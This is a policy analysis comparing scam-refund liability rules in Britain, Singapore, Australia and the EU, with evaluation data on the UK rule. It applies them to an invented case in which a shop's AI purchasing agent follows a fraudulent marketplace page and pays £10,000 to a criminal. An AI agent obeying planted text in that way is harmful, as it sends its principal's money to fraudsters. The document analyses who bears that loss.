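Criminals seem to have exploited gaps in the coverage of Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name a payer types matches the account. The Payment Systems Regulator ordered Britain's largest banks to join. According to the regulator, firms it had not ordered to join handled 20% of Faster Payments in 2021 but received half of the scam payments sent from firms inside the scheme.

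The code had a procedure for banks to settle their shares between themselves. Some firms that answered the regulator's consultation said nobody had used it, because it was complex and expensive.

### Why the regulator chose equal shares

The Payment Systems Regulator split liability equally between sending and receiving banks to give both an adequate incentive quickly, since Parliament had set a deadline. It said the split "is not an attempt at a fine-tuned allocation". A sending bank can refuse a suspicious payment and a receiving bank can block a suspicious account, though neither can catch every scam. The regulator thought receiving banks in particular needed a stronger reason to act, because criminals were using their accounts.

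Most of the 53 respondents to the question about 50:50 accepted that the two banks should share the cost. Several banks wanted a risk-based split that rewarded strong fraud prevention, and a few respondents suggested alternatives, such as charging the whole refund to whichever party was demonstrably at fault. The Payment Systems Regulator saw possible benefits in a formula that took account of each bank's efforts, but said it didn't have the data to build one. It asked Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, to work on one for future use. The rule still divided refunds equally when the evaluation came out in July 2026.

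The regulator originally proposed 50:50 as a default that banks could depart from through negotiation, mediation or dispute resolution under a set of criteria. This would have let any pair of banks split liability by fault if they wanted to. The regulator dropped the idea because the process would add cost and delay refunds, and might favour large banks. Smaller firms said they couldn't cope with the number of disputes. A few consumer groups argued that banks would put effort into disputing liability instead of reducing fraud, an objection that applies to fault rules in general.

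The regulator also rejected unequal shares such as 70:30, partly because the numbers would be hard to pick and partly because unequal shares would give banks different incentives. The second reason is weak, because a good rule would create different incentives if one side can prevent more of the harm. The first reason is better, particularly since the numerical model suggests that a moderately wrong ratio does little harm.

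Under the fixed split, the sending bank decides claims but the receiving bank pays half of any reimbursement, a drawback that a fault rule wouldn't have in the same form. Some people told Frontier Economics that large banks can be unwilling to look closely at low-value cases that a small receiving bank would like to investigate before paying.

### The first year

Frontier Economics evaluated the rule from September 2025 to June 2026. It used compulsory data returns from 23 firms that carry 95% of Faster Payments, 15 replies to a voluntary survey, and 25 interviews with banks, consumer groups, fraud technology companies and others. There was no control group, because the rule took effect across the whole market on the same day. Frontier therefore worked out what should happen if the rule was working and checked whether the evidence fitted.

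The analysis compared April to December 2023 with the twelve months from October 2024. It left out the months in between, when banks knew the rule was coming and may already have been preparing. It dated each scam by when the payment took place. To treat the two periods alike, it measured losses using only scams that victims reported within six months, which made up 80% of reported losses in the earlier period. A regression then adjusted for the peak in losses every summer.

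On this measure, losses fell by 21% after the rule, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent over Faster Payments also fell, from £181 to £116, so a drop in the amount sent can't explain the result. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. It rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value purchase scams.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the rule, and other things changed at about the same time. On 30 October 2024, about three weeks after the rule began, a new law gave banks longer to hold payments they suspected were fraudulent. Confirmation of Payee also expanded in October 2023 and October 2024, although the largest banks had been using it for years.

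The best evidence that the rule itself mattered comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to the payments they handled, cut their rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut them at all. For outgoing payments, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes among the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. The firms with the most to lose under the rule improved the most, as expected if its incentives worked. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and the evaluators accept that some of the weaker firms may have been catching up for other reasons, including pressure from regulators.

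The interviews give limited evidence of the rule's effect on firms. One firm outside the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" and said it had prompted a review of its scam controls led by its chief executive. The firm added new machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were then about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had signed the code were more likely to say the rule sped up work they had already planned.

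### Why receiving banks changed most

In 2023, a sending bank that had signed the code refunded an average of £6,800 on a £10,000 scam, and one outside the code refunded £1,700. The receiving bank generally paid nothing. If the same scam qualifies for a refund today, the sending and receiving banks pay £5,000 each, ignoring the excess. The rule therefore roughly tripled the amount paid by sending banks outside the code and may have lowered it for those inside.

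The receiving bank's share of the liability matters because that bank has information the sending bank lacks. Criminals receive and move stolen money through "mule" accounts that they open or borrow. The receiving bank can see when a new account takes in large sums from strangers and empties within minutes. Before the rule, it had little financial incentive to stop this.

Banks told Frontier Economics that they had since added monitoring of incoming payments, bought tools that spot networks of mule accounts, and sometimes delayed suspicious credits. One signatory of the old code said that without the rule it would not have taken on a major change to its mule controls during another large programme. Banks did less to stop stolen money from being moved on after it arrived. Sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

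Before looking at the results, Frontier Economics also noted that the rule might weaken signatories' incentive to stop outgoing scams, since another bank now pays half. Any fixed split has that trade-off, but in this case most of the additional money came from firms that had been paying very little.

### Costs, refunds and displaced fraud

Victims got back 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. Frontier Economics values this increase at £39 million a year to consumers. Total refunds barely changed because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Some firms saved money and others paid more, with effects ranging from a saving of £14 million a year to an extra cost of £18 million. One firm's costs rose by 2.6% of its revenue.

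Banks also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. About three quarters of that went on prevention. The estimate scales up figures from 17 firms, which found it hard to separate the cost of the rule from what they would have spent anyway.

The evaluators left refunds out of the net benefit because refunds only move money from banks to victims. Subtracting the added costs from the fall in fraud gave a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. They then made two adjustments that rest on assumptions. The first adds £18 million by assuming that scams that take longer than six months to surface, which the £73 million excludes, fell by as much as the others. The second accounts for displacement, where criminals switch to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses to international APP scams rose from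 £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
| Added costs to banks | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit on measured items | 17 to 29 |
| Scams not yet reported, if they fell as much as the rest | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −4 to 8 |

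The final row is close to zero, but it changes a lot if either assumption does. If the slow-to-surface scams fell but the rule displaced nothing, there is a gain of £35 million to £47 million. If those scams didn't fall and the rule caused all of the international increase, there is a loss of £10 million to £22 million.

The evaluators think the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would likely have grown without the rule as more payments moved online and criminals got better AI tools. That is plausible, but they couldn't quantify it. The table also leaves out the distress that victims avoid and the nuisance of delays to legitimate payments.

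Losses to scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges rose by more in pounds, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. They had been rising steadily since the spring of 2023, before the regulator settled the details of the rule. The evaluators' main figures already include many of these losses, so adding them as displacement would count them twice. But most people the evaluators spoke to thought criminals were shifting at least some of their activity to other payment methods.

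### Did customers become careless?

Before the rule, the payments industry predicted that refunds would create moral hazard. EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic money firms, expected consumers to take less care when authorising payments if somebody else covered their losses. Consumer groups replied that nobody wants to be scammed, even with a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator said that neither side had given it quantitative evidence, and kept the standard of caution and the excess as a precaution.

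Because the excess is a small fixed amount, it gives customers the weakest incentive to be careful where the most money is at stake. A £100 excess is two thirds of the loss on a £150 purchase but about 0.1% of the loss on an £85,000 transfer. Some banks had asked for an excess of 5% or 10% instead, which would have kept the incentive in proportion but cost victims of the largest scams thousands of pounds.

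Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less cautious. Banks refused about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, and 0.5% because they concluded the customer was lying. These rates are poor measures of moral hazard because banks told the evaluators that the standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims for lack of care, while others refused none. A few banks also suspected more false claims than they could prove.

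In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed. People can't become less careful because of a refund they have never heard of, so the first year was a weak test of whether refunds have that effect. Later years will be a better test if awareness grows.

### The dispute over the fall in losses

UK Finance, which represents the banking industry, rejected the headline finding on the day the evaluation appeared. UK Finance (2026) pointed to its own annual fraud report, in which APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It said that recording scams by payment date gives an incomplete picture, because victims of investment and romance scams may not realise for months or years that they have lost their money. It added that refunds were not stopping fraud and that only banks were paying for them, although most scams start online or by phone.

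The evaluators had already answered the point about dates. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes many scams that happened before the rule took effect. Its figures also cover business and international payments. When Frontier Economics sorted its own data by claim date and excluded investment scams, its results broadly matched UK Finance's.

That explains the gap between the two sets of numbers, but the rule's effect on investment scams is still unclear. Data from Refundee, a company that represents victims, suggest that people take up to 18 months on average to report these scams. The evaluators collected their data in December 2025, before most investment scams from the rule's first year would have been reported, and say they can draw no conclusion about them. UK Finance is right that the 21% fall covers only part of the problem. But the 19%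 rise it cites isn't evidence that the rule failed, since much of that rise probably comes from scams that predate the rule. An 18-month delay could also mean that some victims miss the 13-month limit for claims.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months, to the end of March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in refundable claims. Consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35, and rejected 3% for lack of care. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most for any quarter. Its dashboard groups claims by the date banks close them, so that record may partly reflect older scams coming to light.

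The dashboard's 88% is higher than the evaluators' 65% because the dashboard leaves out claims that fall outside the rule, such as many payments to crypto exchanges, while the evaluators divided refunds by nearly all confirmed losses. Both figures are averages, and the share of losses refunded at individual banks ranged from 21% to 94%, although some of that gap comes from how firms record their data. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

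### What the first year tested

The rule made refunds compulsory, extended them to firms that had never signed the code, and made the receiving bank pay. The first year's evidence reflects all three changes together, but it supports fairly well the idea that making a second firm pay leads it to act. Receiving banks had paid almost nothing before the rule, and many tightened their controls afterward.

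The British evidence can't show that 50:50 is better than 30:70, because no bank faced any other ratio. It also can't show that a fixed split is better than a fault rule, because Frontier Economics was not asked to compare the rule with alternatives, and the closest thing to a fault test in the old code went unused. Singapore and Australia, which tie payment to a breach of duty, offer a better comparison.

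Online platforms and telecoms companies pay nothing under the British rule, although most scams start on their services. Scams that start on online platforms, including social media and marketplaces, account for 69% of cases and 30% of losses, and those that start with calls or texts account for another 12% of cases and 31% of losses. In the consultation of late 2022, a few respondents asked the Payment Systems Regulator to make social media companies share the cost. The regulator kept the split between the two banks, saying that charging other firms would be complicated and that it lacked the data to set their shares. By July 2026 it was calling for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms firms, and it promised new data by the end of the year on which platforms criminals use.

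The payment system also makes a fixed ratio unusually easy to apply. Every transfer has one sending bank and one receiving bank, the system's records identify both, and a regulator can make both pay. An AI agent's purchase often leaves no record of the developer and deployer, so a 50:50 rule would first need a way to identify them.

### The £10,000 payment

In the invented case, a customer paid a shop £10,000 for kitchen equipment, and the shop's purchasing agent sent the money to a criminal after reading a fraudulent marketplace page. The customer's payment doesn't qualify for a refund under the rule, because the shop is a genuine business that didn't deceive her. The regulator would class her complaint as a civil dispute. Any claim under the rule has to come from the shop, whose payment went to the criminal.

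The shop is covered only if it is a microenterprise and the agent paid by Faster Payments or CHAPS into somebody else's UK account. The rule doesn't apply to card payments or money sent abroad.

It is less clear whether anybody deceived the shop. Under the legal definition, which Frontier Economics reproduces, the dishonest act must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into transferring funds". The 2023 policy statement describes a customer who "has been deceived into granting that authorisation". A small business counts as a consumer under this definition, but software does not. The shop's owner never saw the fraudulent page, and gave the agent permission to spend before the criminal did anything.

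A bank could therefore argue that the criminal fooled a program and deceived no customer. The shop could reply that the criminal manipulated it through its agent, as a thief might by lying to an employee, and that the money went to the wrong person for the wrong purpose. The shop's reading fits the aim of the rule better, since both banks had the same chance to stop the payment whether a person or a program read the page. The bank's reading is closer to the rule's wording, so until a court, the ombudsman or the regulator decides, a bank has an arguable reason to refuse.

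The bank might also argue that the shop was grossly negligent, since it let an agent spend £10,000 without a payment limit. The standard of caution doesn't fit an agent well here either. It requires customers to consider warnings, but if the bank's warning appeared on a screen that only the agent read, it is unclear whether the shop ignored it. The bank would have to prove gross negligence, which banks have so far rarely managed to do against human customers.

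| | If the payment counts as an APP scam | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's bank pays | £4,950 | £0 |
| Criminal's bank pays | £4,950 | £0 |
| Shop bears | £100 | £10,000 |
| Developer pays | £0 | £0 |
| Marketplace pays | £0 | £0 |

The table assumes that the shop's bank deducts the full excess and that the shop still delivers the equipment or returns the customer's money. If the payment doesn't count and the shop goes bankrupt, the customer may lose the £10,000 instead. The developer pays nothing under the rule in either column, and would pay nothing even if it had built the tool that started the transfer, because the rule charges only the firms that run the sending and receiving accounts. To recover anything from the developer or the marketplace, the shop would have to sue under ordinary law and prove fault.

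## Scam rules based on breach of duty: Singapore, Australia and the EU

Singapore, Australia and the EU mostly make a firm pay for a scam only if it breached a duty, whereas Britain makes two banks share the refund even when neither did anything wrong. The duties apply to banks and telecoms companies, and in Australia and the EU also to online platforms. Singapore's rule has applied since 16 December 2024. Australia's duties start on 31 March 2027, and the EU's regulation still needs a final vote in the European Parliament.

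### Singapore: the bank first, then the telecoms company

In December 2021 criminals sent text messages that seemed to come from OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. About 790 customers lost S$13.7 million, and OCBC repaid them all as a goodwill gesture. An industry group then worked on a framework for splitting such losses only among financial firms, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*. Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), and IMDA added telecoms companies because banks use text messages as an official channel.

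The resulting Shared Responsibility Framework splits liability in a set order. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024) lists banks, some payment firms and mobile operators as the firms with duties. The regulators' guidelines set out what each type of firm must do.

| Firm | Duty | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Block high-risk changes, such as adding a payee, for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token | A criminal with stolen login details emptying the account at once |
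| Bank | Alert the customer immediately to a new token or a high-risk change | The criminal working unnoticed |
| Bank | Alert the customer immediately to outgoing payments | The same |
| Bank | Offer a reporting line at all hours and a "kill switch" that lets customers block their own accounts | Losses continuing after the customer notices |
| Bank | Watch for accounts that a criminal is draining quickly, and block or hold the payments | Large losses while the customer is asleep or distracted |
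| Telecoms company | Accept texts that show a sender's name only from authorised bulk-message firms | Texts that carry a bank's name |
| Telecoms company | Block such texts from anyone else | The same |
| Telecoms company | Filter all texts for known phishing links | Links to fake websites |

Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* notes that the regulators added the duty to watch for fraud after public consultation. Under this duty, if an account holds at least S$50,000 and more than half of the balance is transferred out within 24 hours, the bank must either block further payments until the customer confirms them, or notify the customer and hold the payments for at least a day.

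Suppose a customer gets a text that appears to come from a parcel company, types her banking details into a fake website, and loses S$8,000 when a criminal uses them. She reports the loss to her bank, which handles the whole claim. The bank checks whether the scam falls within the framework and whether it met its own duties. If it breached one, for example by sending no alert when the money left, it pays her S$8,000. If the bank met them all, the telecoms company that delivered the text checks its own duties, and pays her S$8,000 if it had not been running its filter. If both firms met their duties, she bears the loss. She can then go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, which handles complaints against financial firms, or to court.

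She doesn't have to prove anything about the firms' systems, which would be very hard for her. She has to wait for the investigation, and the guidelines allow 21 business days for a simple one and 45 for a complex one. Each firm also investigates itself, which is a weakness because the scheme depends entirely on whether the firm admits a failure.

The framework works like negligence, with its list of duties as the standard of care, so a firm that meets its duties pays nothing. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) explains that the regulators expect firms to bear losses "arising from" a failed duty. When no firm has failed a duty, the framework deliberately leaves the loss with the customer. IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) describes a scheme for sharing losses among banks, telecoms companies and consumers. In Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have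 to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams*, Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, says that paying out for breaches "incentivises vigilance by all parties in the ecosystem".

A bank that meets all five duties owes nothing under the framework, so adding a sixth safeguard would not reduce its payouts. It may still add one to protect its reputation, as OCBC's goodwill payments suggest. The telecoms company has a weaker incentive to meet its duties because it comes after the bank in the order of liability. If both firms breached their duties, the bank pays the full S$8,000 and the telecoms company pays nothing. If banks are in breach in a quarter of the cases where a telecoms company also failed, telecoms companies pay for only three quarters of their own failures.

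The framework also covers few scams. It applies only when a criminal obtains a customer's details through digital phishing, by posing as a genuine business or public body, and uses them to make a payment the customer never authorised. It excludes scams that use malicious software and those in which the victim sends the money, such as fake investments and romance scams. Payments that victims made themselves accounted for more than four fifths of the scam reports that Singapore's police received in 2024, and Britain's rule covers such payments.

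There is little evidence on the framework's results, and Singapore has no evaluation comparable to Frontier Economics' study of the British rule. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because banks had already adopted several of the listed controls in 2022, after the OCBC attack. The framework mainly made them liable for losses if they dropped those controls.

### Australia: reasonable steps and shared damages

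Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It covers scams in general, including those where the victim makes the payment, and sets no order in which firms are liable. *AFCA's expanded scam powers raise new questions for insurance brokers* (San Jose, 2026) puts the country's scam losses at A$2.18 billion.

So far the government has brought in banking, telecommunications and "key digital platforms" (Australian Treasury, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026), firms in these sectors will have to set up internal governance for scams, prevent, detect, report and disrupt them, and respond to victims. For much of this, firms must take "reasonable steps", according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). For a bank, that could mean delaying a suspicious transfer.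 A telecoms company might block calls from faked numbers, and a social network might check who is buying its adverts.

Codes for each sector will turn the general duties into specific ones, but no code is in force yet. HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) reports that the decision to bring the three sectors under the framework took effect on 23 May 2026. Five days later, the Treasury published draft codes in two instruments, one for banks and digital platforms and another for telecoms. Firms had to join an outside complaints scheme from 1 September 2026, but most of their duties begin on 31 March 2027. Until then, Australian victims have to rely on older law and banks' goodwill. According to Independent Australia's *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, many victims still carry losses that other countries now refund.

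The maximum penalty is A$50 million per contravention, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Regulators can seek it without waiting for a victim to sue, so it can deter a firm whose failures victims rarely discover. In the numerical model, a careless developer that courts caught one time in ten had no reason to comply until the damages doubled, and a penalty of this size has the same effect as higher damages.

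Victims can also sue for damages. Where several firms failed, the statute divides the loss in proportion to each one's responsibility. Suppose a victim loses A$20,000 to a fake investment advertised on a social network, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to her bank, 30% to the social network and 20% to the telecoms company that carried the criminal's calls. They owe her A$10,000, A$6,000 and A$4,000 respectively. If she sues only the bank, she collects A$10,000. Unlike joint and several liability, this requires her to pursue every firm to recover her full loss, and leaves her to bear the shortfall if one cannot pay.

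Few victims could prove what happened inside three companies, so the complaints process matters more than the courts. A victim first complains to the firms. If that fails, she can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free service whose decisions bind the firm if the victim accepts them. AFCA expects to hear complaints under the framework from March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). Telecoms complaints normally go to a separate ombudsman. Libatique (2026, *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*) thinks a new agreement between the two bodies could change how firms in different sectors share a loss. With one body looking at all the firms, the victim needs to show only that she was scammed and through which services. She may still wait a long time, since somebody has to establish what each firm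 did and how much it mattered.

The Australian Treasury has proposed that firms automatically refund verified losses under A$3,000 without a full investigation. This would add strict liability to a fault-based rule for claims where establishing fault would cost a lot relative to the loss. It would also give firms a reason to keep preventing small scams after they had met every requirement in a code.

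For larger losses, what a firm gains by going beyond its code depends on how courts interpret "reasonable steps". The statute requires courts to consider whether the firm followed its code, but also its size, its services and the risks its customers face. A bank that did only what the code required could therefore still lose a case, and spending more reduces the risk that a court will find it should have done more. A vague standard can also make firms too cautious, so that they delay genuine payments, for example. The law protects a firm from liability for blocking suspicious activity in good faith for up to 28 days while it investigates.

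The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) asks for "clear obligations" and settings that make Australia a less attractive target for scammers. The drafts partly meet the first request. HWL Ebsworth's *Scams Prevention Framework Codes and Rules* calls their requirements "binding, prescriptive" and describes a shift towards compliance-driven regulation. If AFCA and the courts come to treat compliance with the codes as enough to show "reasonable steps", Australia will end up with a checklist much like Singapore's.

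### The EU: one refund without fault, several for failed checks

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the 27 governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest. An extended check that the payee's name matches the account will apply six months later.

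The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) provides for refunds in particular situations rather than as a general right. Its preamble says that refunding every fraud would be "disproportionate and financially very costly" for payment firms and might make customers less careful.

| What happened | What the payer gets | When the payer's bank can refuse |
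|---|---|---|
| A criminal started or altered the payment without the payer's consent | Refund by the end of the next business day, or a decision within 15 business days if the bank has good reason to suspect the payer | It shows the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
| A criminal posed as the consumer's own bank, using that bank's number, email address, website or app | Full refund within 15 business days of the notice and a police report | The same |
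| The check of the payee's name failed | Full refund without delay | The check worked properly |
| The payer's bank had good reason to suspect fraud and did not suspend the payment | The payer bears no loss | It proves it did not break this duty, or the payer acted fraudulently |
| One of the banks did not monitor the payment for fraud | Full refund | It proves that both banks did, or the payer acted fraudulently |

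Only the refund for bank impersonation makes a bank that is not at fault reimburse a payment the customer authorised. It covers only consumers, and only when the criminal posed as their own bank. Someone who pays a criminal posing as a police officer, a courier, an investment adviser or a relative on WhatsApp can't claim it. The Portugal Brief adds that Portuguese police had just reported that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts, which criminals use to pose as relatives, had nearly tripled since September.

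Those victims can still claim under the last three rows of the table. The bank has to prove that it monitored the payment, so the victim doesn't have to prove anything about the bank's systems. In the last two rows, only the payer's own fraud defeats the claim. A customer who was grossly negligent would lose a bank-impersonation claim but would still get a refund if the bank had not monitored her payment at all.

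Refunds for payments that customers never authorised will be slower under the new regulation than under current law in disputed cases. In October 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided a case about a Polish bank customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, she entered her login details, and the criminal took about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court's press release, *Payment services* (2026), explains that the bank must refund her first and may then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. The new regulation lets a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before it pays, so a customer in her position could wait three weeks for money she would get the next day under current law.

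How much a bank gains from extra care depends on the type of scam. It pays for nearly every scam in which someone successfully impersonates it, so preventing one saves it the full loss. It owes nothing for a fake investment if it monitors payments, runs the name check and acts on its suspicions, so better detection would not reduce its refunds. Better detection could even increase them, because a bank must suspend a payment once it has good reason to suspect fraud. A more sensitive system gives the bank more suspicions to act on, and so more cases where it is liable for failing to, than a crude system that meets the minimum. The European Banking Authority has yet to write technical standards, which could narrow the gap by raising that minimum.

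Receiving banks have less reason to act under the EU text than in Britain. The criminal's bank has to return a payment only if the reasons to suspect fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". According to the preamble, this high bar is meant to stop banks from closing the accounts of honest customers who look risky. The criminal's bank must repay the victim's bank if it did no monitoring, but it owes nothing if it monitored the payment and missed the signs. A British receiving bank would pay half in that case.

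### When a platform has to repay the bank

The regulation is the first EU payments law to cover hosting services and telecoms companies, as PwC Legal points out. Telecoms companies must take measures against faked caller numbers and email addresses, but the regulation gives banks no new claim against them, so a bank has to rely on national law to recover money from them. Hosting services, which include social networks, marketplaces and web hosts, can owe the bank everything it paid out.

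Four conditions must hold. The service must have stored illegal content, such as a copy of a bank's website. It must have known about that content, or known facts that would have led a diligent business to recognise it as illegal. It must have failed to remove it quickly. And the content must have led to a payment that the bank had to refund, either because the payer never authorised it or because the criminal posed as the payer's bank.

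Suppose a criminal puts a fake bank login page on a web host. A customer enters her details and loses €4,000, which her bank refunds. Once the bank knows the fraud began with a page online, it must tell the host without undue delay. It does, but the host leaves the page up, and a week later another customer loses €6,000 through it. The bank refunds him and can recover the €6,000 from the host. It bears the €4,000 loss itself unless the host already knew about the page from someone else. Both customers collect from the bank, and the host is liable only to the bank, which can seek recourse after refunding them.

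Under that design, the bank can recover from the platform only refunds it made for unauthorised payments and for bank impersonation. If it refunded a customer because its own monitoring failed, it can't pass the cost to the platform under this provision. If it owed the customer no refund, the platform owes nothing either. So a marketplace that ignores repeated warnings about a fake shop owes nothing under the regulation when a customer authorises a payment to the shop, since the shop never posed as her bank. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says platforms are liable if they learn of fraudulent content and fail to remove it, but this is accurate only for the two kinds of refund.

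The rule gives platforms a strong reason to act on warnings but little reason to look for fraud themselves. The regulation's preamble rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's broader law on online services, a platform doesn't lose its protection just because it searches voluntarily, but it then has to remove any fraud it finds. In Hua and Spier's model, by contrast, a platform often has to inspect users who couldn't pay for the harm they do. The Digital Services Act already requires a similar check by consumer marketplaces, which must collect traders' identity and payment details and try to verify them. The regulation also requires very large platforms and search engines to ask anyone who advertises financial services for proof of authorisation, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse the advert if the proof doesn't arrive.

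### Duties as a checklist

A list of duties tells a firm in advance what it must do and roughly what that will cost, which matters most to small firms. Under the British rule, a small bank pays half of every qualifying scam that passes through its accounts, however careful it was. In Singapore the same bank could install five controls and owe nothing. A list also makes disputes cheaper, because courts can check records to see whether a bank sent an alert, but they need experts to decide whether it should have recognised an unusual payment as fraud. A fault rule depends on courts and regulators detecting breaches, and they will catch a missing alert nearly every time.

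The numerical model shows how accurate the list has to be. The ideal was for each of the two firms to spend 9 on care, for a total cost of 38, and the 50:50 split reached 40.4. Now suppose a regulator writes each firm a list of duties that costs L to follow, and both comply. The total is

200/(1+L) + 2L.

This is below 40.4 when L is between about 6.1 and 13.1, so the regulator can require a third too little or over 40% too much and still do better than an equal split.

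If the list is shorter than that, firms stop spending too early, which is the main objection to checklists. At L = 5 the total is 43.3, and one more pound from either firm would prevent £2.78 of harm. Neither firm will spend it, because a firm that has completed its list keeps none of the saving. Under a 50:50 split, the same pound would save the firm £1.39, so it would keep spending.

Lists of required controls also go out of date. Suppose each firm has a perfect list that costs 9, and criminals find a way round controls that account for 4 of the 9. The firms must still pay for every control but get only the protection that 5 would buy, and the total rises to 51.3. Firms that shared every loss would drop the useless controls, and the total would return to 40.4 if they could buy replacements that worked as well as the old ones had. Singapore's duties for telecoms companies concern text messages,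 so a criminal can avoid them by moving to a messaging app. A regulator can update the list, but that can take a long time. MAS and IMDA consulted on the framework in October 2023, and banks had until June 2025 to implement its fraud-monitoring duty.

If every firm does what the list requires, the victim goes unpaid. In the model, this uncompensated harm is 20 a year when the list is perfect, and 33.3 when each firm's list costs only 5. Defenders of these rules can reply that customers who bear some losses take more care. The first year of the British rule was only a weak test of that argument.

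For AI agents, a checklist would suit some duties much better than others. A deployer either set a payment limit or didn't, and either logged every payment or didn't. A checklist could also require a developer to test whether planted text can steer its model and to publish the result. Training the model well can't be written as a yes-or-no item, so a checklist would tend to make developers test and report without giving them much reason to improve the result.

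### The £10,000 payment under the three rules

In the invented case, a shop's purchasing agent read a fraudulent supplier's page on a marketplace and sent £10,000 to a criminal's account. The shop still delivered its customer's order. This section keeps the sums in pounds so that readers can compare the rules.

The shop would recover nothing under Singapore's framework. The framework protects individuals and sole traders, so it doesn't cover a shop that is a company. A sole trader's claim would also fail, because the shop's own agent made the payment and nobody stole its login details. A sole trader would have a better case if the page had persuaded the agent to type the shop's banking details into a fake login form and the criminal had used them to move the money. The bank would then owe £10,000 if it had failed in one of its five duties. The telecoms company would owe nothing, since no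 text message was involved.

In Australia, the shop could complain after March 2027 if it was small enough to count as a consumer under the framework. The statute's definition of a scam includes indirect attempts to deceive a consumer, which fits an agent better than the British wording does. The marketplace probably has no duties yet, because the government's first phase concentrated on social media, paid search advertising and messaging and left online marketplaces for later. The shop could therefore probably recover only from the banks. Suppose another bank had already reported the criminal's account, the shop's bank had the report but let the payment through, and a court held the shop's bank responsible for 40% of the loss. That bank would pay £4,000 and the shop would bear the remaining £6,000.

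The EU regulation doesn't make clear whether the shop could get a refund. The shop can't claim the refund for bank impersonation, because it isn't a consumer and the criminal posed as a supplier. But a payment also counts as unauthorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. The shop could argue that the criminal did this by planting text that took control of its agent. The bank would answer that the shop had given the agent permission to pay, and that the agent chose a bad supplier. Under the preamble, courts should consider the circumstances in which a customer consented, including any manipulation. This helps the shop a little.

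If the shop won that argument, its bank would owe it £10,000 by the next business day. The bank could delay, and perhaps refuse, by arguing that the shop was grossly negligent in letting software use its banking login. If the bank paid, and the marketplace had ignored an earlier complaint about the page, the bank could recover the whole sum from the marketplace. If the shop lost the argument, it would get a refund only if one of the banks had failed in its checks. Even a working name check might not stop the payment, because the warning would go to the agent, which might pay anyway.

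| | Singapore | Australia, shop's bank 40% responsible | EU, payment unauthorised and marketplace ignored a complaint | EU, payment authorised and banks did their checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop bears | £10,000 | £6,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Shop's bank bears | £0 | £4,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Marketplace bears | £0 | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Developer bears | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The EU text would also let the shop prevent the loss with little effort. Banks must let customers set a maximum for each payment, refuse any order above it, and by default wait four hours before a higher limit set online or by phone takes effect. If the shop had set a limit of £500, its bank would have refused the agent's payment.

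The developer pays nothing under any of the three regimes, because none of them gives it a duty. The EU comes closest, with a rule for companies that supply the technology banks use to confirm a customer's identity. If such a company doesn't provide the services the identity check needs, it is liable for direct losses in proportion to its failure, up to the amount of the payment. An agent developer that also ran those checks could be liable under that rule if a check malfunctioned, but not if its model obeyed a fraudulent page.

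## The EU's Product Liability Directive: every maker in the chain can be sued

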